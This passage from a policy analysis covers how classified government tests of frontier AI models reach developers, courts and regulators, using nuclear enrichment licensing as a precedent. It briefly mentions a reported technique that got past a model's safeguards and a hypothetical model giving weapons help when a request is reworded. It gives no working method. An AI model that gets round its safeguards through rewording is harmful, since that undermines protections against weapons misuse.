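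Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong hands. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

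Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. The company offered government testers expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with computing power and technical staff. According to Noqta, a Tunisian technology site, Lutnick warned that the controls could return if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

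It is unclear how much the technical repair contributed to the decision. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already considered the old safeguards that strong, the promises probably mattered at least as much as the new classifier.

Nothing on the public record shows that the evidence against Fable 5 was classified. It came from a private company, and Anthropic eventually got to examine it and repeat the test. Anthropic's best defence was that it had tried the same prompts on eight other models. A developer facing a finding from a classified test might never see the prompts, in which case it couldn't make that comparison.

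### How a developer can contest a finding

Most classified tests are voluntary and their findings are not binding, so a developer that thinks the NNSA made a mistake can only ask it to reconsider. The NSA's designation of covered models has no published appeal process either. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) warns that testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it. The lack of an appeal process is most harmful when the government uses a finding to restrict a model.

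Under the export rules, a company can apply for the licence or ask the Under Secretary who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security to reconsider. Neither request goes to an independent judge. The Under Secretary was Jeffrey Kessler, whose superior had signed the letter. In July, Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law didn't require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

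Members of Congress can write to a department with questions on a developer's behalf, which may push it to explain itself but can't lift a restriction. On June 18, four members, two from each party, sent Lutnick *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), asking for the facts and technical evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and who could restore access. They requested a reply by June 26 and suggested a classified meeting if necessary.

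A court can review export control decisions, although Congress has exempted them from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A company would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The argument about powers looks fairly strong. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but the *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that someone who prompts a model and reads its reply never receives its weights or source code. The department might answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its replies. The essay finds this unconvincing, because people can also reverse engineer ordinary software from the version that runs on a computer, and sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export.

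A company called Legion Legaltech made similar arguments in a lawsuit on June 23. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

A developer could win that argument without seeing classified evidence, but would need the evidence to show that the finding itself was wrong. The closest precedent is probably a 2014 appeals court ruling for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to give up wind farm projects near a Navy training site. The court held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond, but did not require the government to disclose anything classified. If courts treated AI developers the same way, a company might get an unclassified summary of a test but not the questions or the answer key. Judges can read classified evidence in private, but few could tell whether a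 model's answer about weapon design was correct.

Before restricting a model because of a secret finding, officials could run the same prompts on several models already on the market and tell the developer how many of those models succeeded. The developer would learn almost nothing about the prompts from that number. If most of the other models succeeded too, the developer could argue, as Anthropic did, that taking its own model off the market would protect hardly anyone.

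## How findings reach civilian regulators

Developers need classified findings to fix their models, and civilian regulators need them to judge whether the fixes were good enough or whether the company told the public the truth. No American agency is responsible for approving frontier models, so the bodies that might use these findings are a testing centre, a consumer protection agency, two state offices, a European regulator and private auditors. Few of their staff appear to hold security clearances.

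### Who might receive a finding

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the civilian body best placed to receive these findings, although it can't order a company to do anything. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's job as leading "unclassified evaluations" and coordinating with the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that its work also includes tests in classified environments.

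The centre has also recruited cleared staff. NIST advertised a post there for a cyber specialist who already held a Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely guarded intelligence (TS/SCI). The duties included turning test results into risk briefings for senior officials. The advertisement doesn't show how many cleared people the centre has. A TS/SCI clearance doesn't normally give a Commerce Department employee access to Restricted Data, which requires an Energy Department clearance. The centre could therefore probably receive an NSA finding about hacking more easily than an NNSA finding about weapon design.

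Nothing obliges the NSA to share its findings with regulators. The clause on sharing results in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) mentions developers and researchers, but not regulators or states. Another part of the order directs officials to help state and local authorities get covered models for cyber defence, where appropriate. A state could therefore be running a model whose test results it isn't allowed to see. The August framework may add recipients, but it is unpublished. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks Trump to release it.

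The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that deceive consumers. If a developer advertised its model as unable to help with weapons and the NNSA had found that it could, the FTC might have a case. FTC staff can legally receive classified information if they have clearances and a need to know, but the agency doesn't seem to have published whether any of its AI investigators have clearances. The FTC has long experience of protecting companies' trade secrets, but that work doesn't require a facility cleared for classified information.

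The FTC has a link to the intelligence agencies through the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force and that one of the vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in 2025. Ferguson may see classified findings there, but he couldn't pass them to FTC lawyers who lack clearances.

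California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the country's first frontier AI safety law, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Plural Policy, a site that tracks bills, notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records act. Developers may also redact their published safety frameworks to protect national security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. These provisions allow California to keep companies' information confidential, but it is harder for a state to hold federal secrets.

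The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13549* (2010) sets the rules for sharing classified information with state officials. A federal agency has to sponsor a state official's clearance, which normally goes no higher than Secret. The state can store documents only up to that level, at a site that federal officials have inspected, unless a federal agency runs the site. The information stays under federal control, and state disclosure laws don't apply to it. The order doesn't change the Atomic Energy Act, so a state would need separate permission from the Energy Department to see Restricted Data.

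The Office of Emergency Services happens to be a good recipient, because the order lists emergency management staff as eligible for clearances. The office also helps run the state's counterterrorism intelligence centre, so some of its employees probably have clearances already. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives the work to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department's head could qualify as an appointed state official, but technical staff at a financial regulator fit the order's list less well. Neither state seems to have announced that anyone may read classified AI test results.

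A governor can get access without a background investigation after signing a nondisclosure agreement, but can't delegate that access. A governor briefed on an alarming finding therefore couldn't explain it to uncleared staff at the office that administers the state's AI law. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *New Order on State, Local Access to Classified Info* that sharing information this way excludes people who lack clearances, and that some qualified people may choose not to get one. A state official who suspects a problem from public evidence can discuss it freely, but after a briefing would have to avoid confirming the suspicion.

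Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the EU's AI Office, has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine companies that break the rules. Some Commission officials hold EU clearances, and a 2007 agreement allows the United States and the EU to exchange classified information. But an American agency would have to agree to the release, and Restricted Data would need a separate agreement under the Atomic Energy Act. An American developer can't hand over a classified result on its own authority, even if the AI Office demands all its test results. The AI Office is therefore more likely to run its own tests than to receive classified American results.

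The auditors that six companies promised to hire under the White House accord of September 2026 are the least likely to see a classified finding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes their task as checking whether a company's internal controls work. They report to a committee of the company's board, not to the government. A private firm needs a government sponsor to get approval to hold classified information, and none of the accord's four commitments provides for one. The companies agreed to hire auditors by December 31, but Stan found no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

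In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commercial auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors. One useful rule would require them to disclose what they were not allowed to see. Otherwise, a board might assume a clean audit covers weapons risks that the auditor could not check.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from July, would give outside assessors a much larger role. The Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It would also set up a secure way to submit the assessors' reports, which state attorneys general could opt in to receive.

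The bill lists independence and technical qualifications among the matters for the licensing rules, but not security clearances, though officials could add them. An assessor could lose its licence for failing to warn that a model it had approved was too poorly protected. An assessor without clearances could therefore be punished for missing a danger that only a classified test had found.

### Who controls a secret once it is shared

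Under the government's classification rules, an agency may normally pass another agency's classified information to anyone with a clearance and a need to know, including state officials. But the agency that created the information can mark it ORCON ("originator controlled"), which bars anyone from passing it on without that agency's permission. Intelligence agencies often use this marking.

Suppose the NNSA bases a test question on a CIA report about why a foreign weapons programme failed. If the CIA has restricted its report, the NNSA has to apply the same restriction to any finding that reveals the report's contents. It must ask the CIA before showing the finding to CAISI, and someone must ask again before it goes to the FTC. CAISI can't avoid this by restating the finding in its own memo, because it has no power to declassify the memo.

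Letting an agency block the release of a finding helps protect its sources. A regulator might see no harm in a sentence about a common mistake in weapons programmes, while the CIA knows that only one informant could have reported it. But an agency can also block a finding that would embarrass it, and the regulator can't easily tell which reason applies. The rules forbid classifying information to avoid embarrassment, but only someone who already has access to the information can challenge the classification.

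The testing agency could avoid much of the delay by deciding before the test who can receive the result. Officials would have more reasons to refuse access after a bad result. The agency could list the regulators that will need the result, choose test questions whose originators agree to that list, and write a releasable summary along with the full report.

Agency heads can also disclose classified information to people without clearances when there is an imminent threat to life. This would cover a warning about an attack in progress, but probably not a routine decision about whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

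### Five ways to pass on a finding

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared staff at the regulator | The full classified report | Advice to colleagues | The staff can't explain their advice |
| Sanitised summary | The report, rewritten by the testing agency | A page or two for readers without clearances | Numbers and doubts disappear, and readers can't see what is missing |
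| Classified annex | The secret reasons for a public decision | A decision that cleared readers and judges can check in full | The public part may not justify the decision |
| Pass or fail certificate | A score and a threshold | One word about one version of a model | Readers don't know what the test covered |
| Cleared intermediary | The full report and the regulator's questions | A reasoned judgement | The intermediary may lack independence or expertise |

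Staff with security clearances learn the most about the findings, but they are useful only if the person making the decision also has a clearance. If a regulator has one cleared employee and five commissioners without clearances, the commissioners have to rely on that employee's judgment when they vote. The employee may also have no colleagues with whom to discuss whether the test was sound.

A sanitised summary can reach all the recipients, but the testing agency decides what to cut, so a fixed form would help. The form could, for example, require the agency to report whether the model passed a threshold set in advance, whether the graders disagreed, and how the model compared with others already on the market. If the agency left a field blank, the regulator would at least know that something was missing.

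A classified annex preserves the evidence for anyone who may later need to check it, such as a judge or an inspector general. It suits a federal regulator with a cleared facility. An annex classified above Secret would be useless to a state office that can't store it. The company may also be unable to read the reasons for a decision against it.

Certificates look attractive because a pass reveals almost nothing. A failure is more sensitive, so an agency might publish only passes, but people would soon read a missing certificate as a failure. Certificates also go out of date whenever the developer changes the model.

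Britain's centre for examining equipment from the Chinese company Huawei is a useful precedent for a cleared intermediary. Huawei paid for the centre, whose staff held high-level clearances and could inspect the company's source code. A senior official from the intelligence agency GCHQ chaired a board that oversaw the work and published yearly reports. In 2018 the board reported that it could give only "limited assurance" that the risks were under control, and explained in general terms what was wrong with Huawei's engineering. The board's willingness to publish criticism would have made a favourable report more credible.

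An intermediary is probably the best choice for the FTC and the states, which could send written questions and get answers without storing any secrets. A suitable one would be hard to find for AI. The national laboratories have the right experts, but they work for the Energy Department and may have run the test themselves. A review panel from outside the testing agency would be more independent, although it would need members who understand both weapons and language models.

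### One finding in four versions

Suppose a national laboratory tests a new model on 40 tasks involved in producing nuclear material. With its safeguards removed, the model gives correct help on six of them, while the best model already on the market does so on one. One of the six is a step that held up a real weapons programme for two years. The normal version refuses five of the six tasks but helps with that step when a tester rewords the request. One of the three graders thinks a good engineer could have found the same help elsewhere.

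| Version | Readers | Content | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Cleared weapons specialists | Every question, answer and mark, with the results above | Nothing |
| Classified summary | The regulator's cleared staff | "Six of 40 tasks solved, against one for the best rival. Safeguards blocked five of the six, but not the most serious. One of three graders dissented." | The answers, so readers can't check the marking |
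| Sanitised summary | The regulator's other staff | "The model gave some help that other models do not. Its safeguards blocked most of this help. We recommend further work." | The numbers, the dissent and the seriousness of the gap |
| Public sentence | Everyone | "The government has evaluated the model and is working with the developer on appropriate safeguards." | Whether the test found anything |

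A regulator with the classified summary could insist that the developer close the gap before release, but one with only the sanitised summary might reasonably allow the release, because "most" makes the remaining problem sound minor. The public sentence would still be true if the model had failed all 40 tasks. The officials who shortened the report did not have to lie, and each could give a security reason for every cut.

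### What a vague statement is worth

The earlier example, with its invented error rates, shows how much is lost with such a sentence. Of the 660 models that passed the proxy test, 4.5% were dangerous. The classified test flagged 90 of them, including 27 dangerous ones, and cleared 570, including 3 dangerous ones, so a cleared model had about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous.

Now suppose that the regulator hears only a reassuring statement, which officials issue for every cleared model and for half of the flagged ones, regardless of whether those are dangerous. On average, the statement covers 570 + 45 = 615 models, of which 3 + 13.5 = 16.5 are dangerous. The risk for a model with the statement is 16.5 ÷ 615, or about 2.7%. The test is as accurate as before, but the regulator gets less than half of the reassurance it could have given.

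| Share of flagged models that still get the statement | Risk after hearing it |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| One in ten | 1.0% |
| Half | 2.7% |
| All | 4.5% |

If officials issue a misleading statement for even one flagged model in ten, the remaining risk nearly doubles. The regulator learns nothing from the statement if officials issue the same one for every model they test.

In this example, a regulator could treat silence as a flag, because officials stay silent only about flagged models, 30% of which are dangerous. In reality a regulator can't, because silence may also mean that the agency never tested the model. An agency could make its statements and silences more useful by publishing, before any test, which models it will test and the exact wording it will use for each result. A cleared inspector could check every year that the wording matched the findings.

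### Decisions based on evidence the company can't see

Even a regulator that receives the full finding may struggle to act on it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, federal agencies generally have to give reasons for their decisions, and courts check those reasons against the record the agency had when it decided. To make a general rule, an agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider public comments. In a 1973 case about pollution from cement plants, the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency can't base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows.

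The ordinary public rulemaking process would be awkward for a regulator that wanted to set a safety threshold from classified test results. The process has an exception for military and foreign affairs, but a safety rule for commercial products might not qualify. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to use the ordinary public process for all its rules under the bill.

When a regulator makes a decision about a particular company, the main obstacle to using secret evidence is the constitutional right to due process. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled for William Greene, an engineer who had lost his security clearance and his job because of statements by people he wasn't allowed to question. The Court held that officials couldn't use such a procedure without clear authority from Congress or the president. Decisions based on secret evidence would therefore be much more likely to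 survive a court challenge if a law on frontier AI expressly allowed such evidence.

Mark and Scher think the due process concerns about a system for approving AI models are negligible, but they advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. They also expect agencies would need new legislation from Congress. Secret evidence makes the due process problem more serious because a company can't see the evidence to correct mistakes in it.

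Courts sometimes accept classified evidence. In 2004 the appeals court in Washington upheld the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to revoke the licences of two Saudi pilots. The Transportation Security Administration had judged them a security threat on evidence that the judges read in private and the pilots never saw. An AI regulator might act on an NNSA finding in a similar way. But the pilots lived abroad, which weakened their constitutional claims, and an American developer would have a stronger case.

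The Ralls ruling on wind farms showed that a company can expect to see at least the unclassified evidence. The appeals court for the western states, including California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has gone further. In 2012 it held that the Treasury, which had frozen an Islamic charity's assets, should have tried to give the charity an unclassified summary of the classified evidence or let a cleared lawyer see it. The charity still lost because the court thought these steps wouldn't have changed the outcome.

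Agencies and judges often avoid the problem by relying only on public evidence. The Federal Communications Commission had received classified material from security agencies when it revoked China Telecom's American licence in 2021, but it based its decision on the unclassified record. The appeals court upheld the decision the next year. In 2025 the Supreme Court did not consider the government's classified evidence when it upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok.

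An AI regulator could use a classified finding to decide what to investigate. If a classified test showed that a model gave dangerous help with chemistry, the regulator could ask for an unclassified chemistry test and base its decision on that result. The company could then see the evidence and dispute it. The regulator would have to be careful, since an unusually specific request could reveal the classified finding.

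State regulators are even less able to use classified findings. If California sued a developer and offered a classified finding as evidence, the federal government could block it by invoking the state secrets privilege. The EU's AI Office would also find it hard to defend a fine based on classified American findings. In the Kadi case of 2013, the EU's highest court upheld the cancellation of an asset freeze because the authorities had produced no evidence for their accusations.

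Open tests can't solve the problem for nuclear weapon design, because nobody can grade the answers without Restricted Data. A fair decision there probably requires judges, regulators and company lawyers who all have security clearances. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already allows this arrangement for plants built on classified technology.

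## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses plants built on classified technology

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the civilian agency that licenses American nuclear reactors and the plants that make their fuel. Since 1991 it has also had to review applications for uranium enrichment plants, whose most important machines are secret.

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that reactors split to release energy, and most reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% (World Nuclear News, *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant*, 2026). Weapons usually need around 90%, and the same kinds of machine can enrich uranium to either level. Today's commercial plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas fast enough to separate atoms of slightly different weight. Laser enrichment uses light tuned precisely to act on only one form of uranium.

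The key details of both technologies are Restricted Data. Governments have good reason to guard these details. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he worked for a supplier to the enrichment industry. Pakistan used the designs to make material for its bombs.

The federal government owned all the country's enrichment plants until the 1990s, so it didn't need a civilian regulator to review their classified technology. Then private companies wanted to build their own. In 1990 Congress required the NRC to hold a formal hearing before licensing any such plant, and in 1992 it barred the agency from handing the licensing over to the states.

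The laser process came from a private Australian company, Silex Systems. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of it as Restricted Data, apparently the only time it has used its power to classify privately generated information. If an AI company found a nuclear secret in the output of its own model, this would probably be the closest precedent.

### Rules for people, buildings and evidence

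According to the eCFR (1980), the government's online edition of federal regulations, Part 25 of the NRC's regulations covers plant employees, contractors and hearing participants who may need classified information. They can apply for NRC clearances, which are also called Q and L. The programme seems small, since the NRC expects about 54 cleared people a year to report something that could affect their clearance.

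Under Part 95, which deals with buildings and computers, the NRC must approve any site where a company keeps classified material. The NRC's *Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and Restricted Data* also describes a second kind of licensee, which keeps no classified material and whose staff only read it at a government site or another cleared site. Part 95 applies only up to the Secret level because nobody may forward Top Secret information to a licensee (eCFR, 1980).

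The rules for using secret evidence in hearings are older. Their purpose, according to the eCFR's *Special Procedures Applicable to Adjudicatory Proceedings Involving Restricted Data* (1976), is to protect secrets "with minimum impairment of procedural rights".

### From application to licence

The most recent case is the laser plant that Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) wants to build in Paducah, Kentucky, beside a former government enrichment plant. GLE plans to recover usable uranium from the depleted uranium the government stores there. Silex owns 51% of GLE and the Canadian company Cameco owns the rest, so foreign shareholders control a company that holds classified American nuclear information.

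The review went roughly like this:

1. GLE filed a first version of its environmental report in December 2024. It filed its safety and safeguards analysis on June 27, 2025. Parts of the application were classified.
2. NRC staff accepted the application for detailed review on August 4, 2025. They gave GLE until March 2026 to submit its plan for protecting classified material.
3. In March 2026 the NRC announced the case in the Federal Register and gave opponents 60 days to ask for a hearing.
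4. Staff with clearances reviewed the classified parts alongside the rest. They then wrote a safety evaluation and an environmental impact statement.
5. The NRC issued the licence at the end of November 2026.

In its March notice, *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC; (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)* (2026), the NRC promised to publish the staff's two reports except for the portions its rules allow it to withhold. Those rules protect trade secrets and security details as well as classified information, so text missing from the published reports is not always classified.

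Outsiders can still argue about much of what matters. The main dangers to a plant's neighbours include leaks of uranium hexafluoride, which forms a toxic acid in moist air, and people can ask how much uranium hexafluoride the plant will store without knowing how the laser works. They can also ask about waste, water, and the money set aside for dismantling the plant.

A licensed company can't start enriching uranium until NRC inspectors confirm that it built the plant as the licence requires.

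### What the Energy Department decides

The NRC decides whether to license a plant, but it shares control of the secrets with the Energy Department.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether information about the plant is classified | Classification officials at the Energy Department, the NRC or both, using written guides |
| Whether to declassify Restricted Data | The Energy Department |
| Who at the plant or in a hearing gets a clearance | The NRC |
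| Whether a cleared opponent may see information from another agency | The NRC, but the other agency can refuse |
| Whether a building may hold classified material | The NRC |
| Whether the plant is safe and compatible with national security | The NRC |
| Whether the company gets government uranium or funding | The Energy Department |

The main classification guide for the Paducah plant is a joint document of the two agencies and is itself classified as Secret Restricted Data. The judges at a hearing can't reconsider a classification decision made under it, so an opponent can't argue in the licensing case that officials have classified something harmless.

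The system is open to clerical mistakes. In August 2026 the French-owned company Orano had an application pending for a centrifuge plant in Tennessee. The NRC's *Notice of Receipt of Application for License* (2026) wrongly listed the classification guides for Silex's laser process as governing the plant, probably because the NRC had copied the passage from the Paducah notice.

The commissioners who head the NRC must find that a licence would not be "inimical to the common defense and security". This test is much broader than a technical safety question, such as whether a pipe might leak, and it became important when physicists asked the NRC to consider the spread of nuclear weapons.

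### What opponents may see

Opponents may need two kinds of sensitive but unclassified information. One kind covers the protection of nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage. In the Paducah case, anyone who wanted this kind had to apply within 10 days of the notice. They had to explain why they needed it for a specific objection, show that they or their expert could understand it, give their fingerprints, and pay $369 per person.

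Opponents, their lawyers and their expert witnesses all need a full clearance to see classified information, which they can read and store only at an approved site. The NRC published a detailed timetable for access to the unclassified material but none for the classified material. Someone who applied for a clearance on the first day would probably still have been waiting when the 60-day period for objections ended.

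If a case does reach a hearing, secret evidence goes through these steps:

1. All parties have to avoid using classified evidence where practicable, even if everyone in the room has a clearance.
2. A party that can't avoid it files an unclassified notice describing the subject, the classification level and why the evidence matters.
3. If another party lacks clearances, the judges can rearrange the hearing or suspend it, normally for no more than 100 days.
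4. The party offering the evidence gives everyone an unclassified statement of what it contains, "as accurately and completely as possible".
5. The judges hear objections and decide whether that statement can replace the secret evidence without harming any party or the public.
6. If it can't, the judges may admit the secret evidence, provided that it is clearly relevant and leaving it out would do harm.
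7. In weighing the evidence, they have to take into account that a party without access had no chance to rebut it.

Step 5 is the most useful part for AI. An agency that writes a sanitised summary of an AI test also decides alone whether the summary is good enough. In an NRC hearing, judges who can read the original decide this, and they must give reasons if they find the summary inadequate.

The rules are weaker on access. The commissioners may refuse it on national security grounds, and they can't grant access to another agency's information if that agency objects in writing. Step 7 is also vague. Judges are to give the evidence whatever weight is "appropriate under the circumstances", so a judge could discount it heavily or hardly at all.

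Shorter schedules make the problem worse. For the Orano plant, the commissioners want a decision on any contested case within 315 days of the notice. The NRC can take until day 190 to finish checking a person who wants the protected but unclassified security information. Even if judges approved access that same day, the opponent's objection and the replies to it could take another 60 days. That would leave about 65 days for a ruling on whether to hear the objection, and then for the evidence, the hearing and the decision, so a 100-day pause for clearances wouldn't fit.

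### The hearing that never took place

The Paducah case was supposed to have a hearing even if no one opposed it. Under the March 2026 plan, a panel of three judges would have checked whether the staff's review was adequate, without repeating all of it, and would have paid particular attention to any unique features of the plant.

Two opponents also asked for a contested hearing. One, an environmental group called the Kentucky Resources Council, questioned whether an old deal giving GLE access to the government's leftover uranium was legal, according to WKMS's *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process* (2026). NRC staff argued that neither opponent had standing or a valid objection. The judges ended the contested case on July 9, and the council appealed.

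On July 13 the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board preparing the other hearing asked the commissioners for a classification adviser. Its *Request to Commission* (2026) sought help with discussing the laser process "as openly and transparently as practicable" without disclosing secrets. The request was sensible, since the process was the plant's most unusual feature and its most secret.

Six weeks later the commissioners cancelled that hearing. The NRC's *Order* (2026) reopened the contested case that the judges had ended and declared that the case counted as the hearing the law requires. So Paducah seems to have received its licence without any judge questioning the staff about the laser.

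The commissioners had introduced this approach for the Orano plant earlier in August, mainly to make hearings more efficient. Commissioner Matthew Marzano objected at the time, arguing that Congress had designed the hearing as a comprehensive public examination of the licensing decision, and that treating early rulings against opponents as sufficient "hollows out" the requirement. He still voted with the other four commissioners to cancel the Paducah hearing. The transcript in the NRC's *Affirmation Session* (2026) shows that the commission's secretary called the vote in a public teleconference and invited comments, but no commissioner made any.

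Marzano's objection to the policy is convincing, especially for a plant with classified technology. When most of the public can't read the evidence, a hearing before cleared judges is one of the few chances for someone outside the review team to question it. The cancelled hearing would have added perhaps three months.

### Four plants compared

Paducah was the sixth enrichment plant to enter licensing. The first, in Louisiana, never got a licence, and its backers withdrew in 1998 after seven years. The table shows how long the reviews of four later plants took, from the main application to the licence.

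| Plant | Technology | Application | Licence | Months | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana Energy Services, New Mexico | European centrifuges | December 2003 | June 2006 | 30 | Operating since 2010, now as Urenco USA |
| American Centrifuge Plant, Ohio | American centrifuges | August 2004 | April 2007 | 32 | A small group of machines started up in 2023; the full plant is unbuilt |
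| GLE, North Carolina | Laser | June 2009 | September 2012 | 39 | Never built; licence ended in January 2021 |
| GLE, Kentucky | Laser | June 2025 | November 2026 | 17 | Licensed, but GLE has not made a final investment decision |

The first three reviews averaged almost 34 months, so the NRC's claim to have reviewed Paducah twice as fast as earlier plants is fair. The cancelled hearing accounts for little of the difference, because Paducah would have taken only about 20 months even with another three. The staff had also reviewed GLE's laser process once before, which probably helped, although the company has since moved on to what the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)* calls an "industrial sized separator".

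The companies found it easier to get a licence than to build a plant. The company behind the Ohio plant went bankrupt in 2014 and emerged under a new name. GE and Hitachi, which then controlled GLE, lost interest in the North Carolina plant as demand for enriched uranium fell after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The government now wants more domestic enrichment. In January 2026 the Energy Department announced $2.7 billion for it over ten years, according to the WISE Uranium Project, which keeps a log of such plants.

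Secrecy doesn't seem to have caused the long reviews or played much part in the arguments. In New Mexico, state officials and campaign groups mostly fought over the waste and the cost of disposing of it. In Ohio, North Carolina and Kentucky, no opponent reached a contested hearing on the merits. The NRC has shown that a civilian agency can review secret technology and issue a licence. But it has had very little practice with the hardest situation its rules cover, where cleared experts on opposing sides argue over classified evidence.

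### The physicists' petition

In November 2010 the American Physical Society, the main professional body for US physicists, asked the NRC to change its rules. The society wanted every company applying to build an enrichment plant, or a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, to assess how the project might contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The NRC was reviewing GLE's North Carolina application at the time.

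The physicists worried that laser enrichment might need less space and electricity than centrifuges, which could make a secret plant much harder for inspectors and satellites to find. They also thought that a commercial success in the United States would encourage other countries to develop the technology. They believed the NRC should assess these risks before licensing a plant, because nobody could undo the demonstration.

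In 2013, after licensing the North Carolina plant, the NRC refused to require applicants to assess proliferation risk. It said that its existing rules on security, nuclear material and classified information covered proliferation, and that an assessment by the applicant would add little.

The NRC inspects a plant's guards, clearances and locked rooms, which are the right defence against someone stealing the technology, as Khan did. They do much less to address the risk created by the plant's success. A foreign government could then learn, without stealing anything, that laser enrichment works on a commercial scale, and that knowledge alone could persuade it to fund its own programme.

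The NRC's stronger objection was to having the company write the assessment. An enrichment company knows little about foreign weapons programmes and has an obvious interest in finding that its plant is harmless. But the government could write it instead. The State Department already prepares proliferation assessments when the United States negotiates nuclear trade agreements, with a classified annex where necessary, and the NRC has staff cleared to read that kind of material. The commissioners could then use the assessment when they decide whether a licence would harm national security, as the law already requires them to do.

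It is too early to tell whether the physicists were right about the danger, because no commercial laser plant has operated anywhere and so no country has had a successful one to copy.

### What AI regulators could borrow

The NRC's experience is good evidence that a civilian regulator can employ cleared staff and still publish most of its reasoning. CAISSI could do the same if some of its staff got clearances for Restricted Data. Developers could copy the second kind of licensee under Part 95. Their cleared employees would read test findings at a government site, so the developers wouldn't have to build or run cleared facilities.

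Dividing documents into public and secret parts would also work, since the regulator could publish its evaluation of a developer's safety case with the secret passages removed. The joint classification guides are worth copying too. If the NNSA and CAISI agreed before a test which kinds of result were secret, officials would have less to argue about afterward. At least part of such a guide would need to be public, unlike the main guide for Paducah.

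Hearings before cleared judges would be most useful when a regulator wanted to block or restrict a model. The judges could read the classified finding, decide whether the developer had received a fair summary, and give the finding less weight if it hadn't. The NRC's panels usually combine a lawyer with scientists or engineers, and a panel for AI would probably need one expert on weapons and another on language models.

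The largest difference between NRC licensing and government testing of AI is that nobody can build an enrichment plant without a licence. The NRC can refuse a company that doesn't hand over its secrets, wait for clearances and answer questions, so companies have a strong reason to cooperate. An AI developer can decline most government tests and still release its model. If a government copied the NRC's procedures without its power to refuse, AI companies could ignore even a careful review.

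Classified AI testing also differs in who holds the secret. GLE knows how its laser works and explains it to the NRC, so the company can spot errors in the staff's review. In a classified AI test, the secret belongs to the government, and the developer may not be allowed to know why its model failed. The NRC's rules protect outsiders who can't see the evidence, but they were written for cases in which the applicant usually can. An AI regulator would have to rely much more than the NRC does on the summary and the judges.

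A further problem is that classified information matters more to a decision about an AI model than to one about an enrichment plant. Much of a plant's safety depends on ordinary chemistry and engineering that outsiders can check, but judging whether a model can help design a weapon may depend almost entirely on classified answers. Some of those answers may be Top Secret, which the NRC's system for licensees doesn't cover.

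The timescales also differ. An enrichment plant runs for decades on much the same design, and the company has to ask the NRC before making major changes, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Even the 17 months for Paducah would span several generations of models, and the 100 days that judges can allow for clearances is more than three times the longest period the NSA gets with a covered model.

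A regulator could do much of the slow work before a model arrived. It could clear a few people at each developer, approve the buildings, agree on the classification guide and appoint the judges. That would leave only the test, the summary and any dispute for the weeks before a release. It could also license the developer's safety programme for several years and set limits on its models' capabilities, so that only a model near those limits would need a full review. The NRC already does something similar at Paducah, where the licence lets GLE enrich uranium to any level up to 8% without further approval.

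## What Congress and the public are told

Most people affected by a test of a frontier model will never hold a security clearance, so they have to rely on what the government publishes. Until June 2026, CAISI was the most useful government source on the subject.

### What CAISI used to publish

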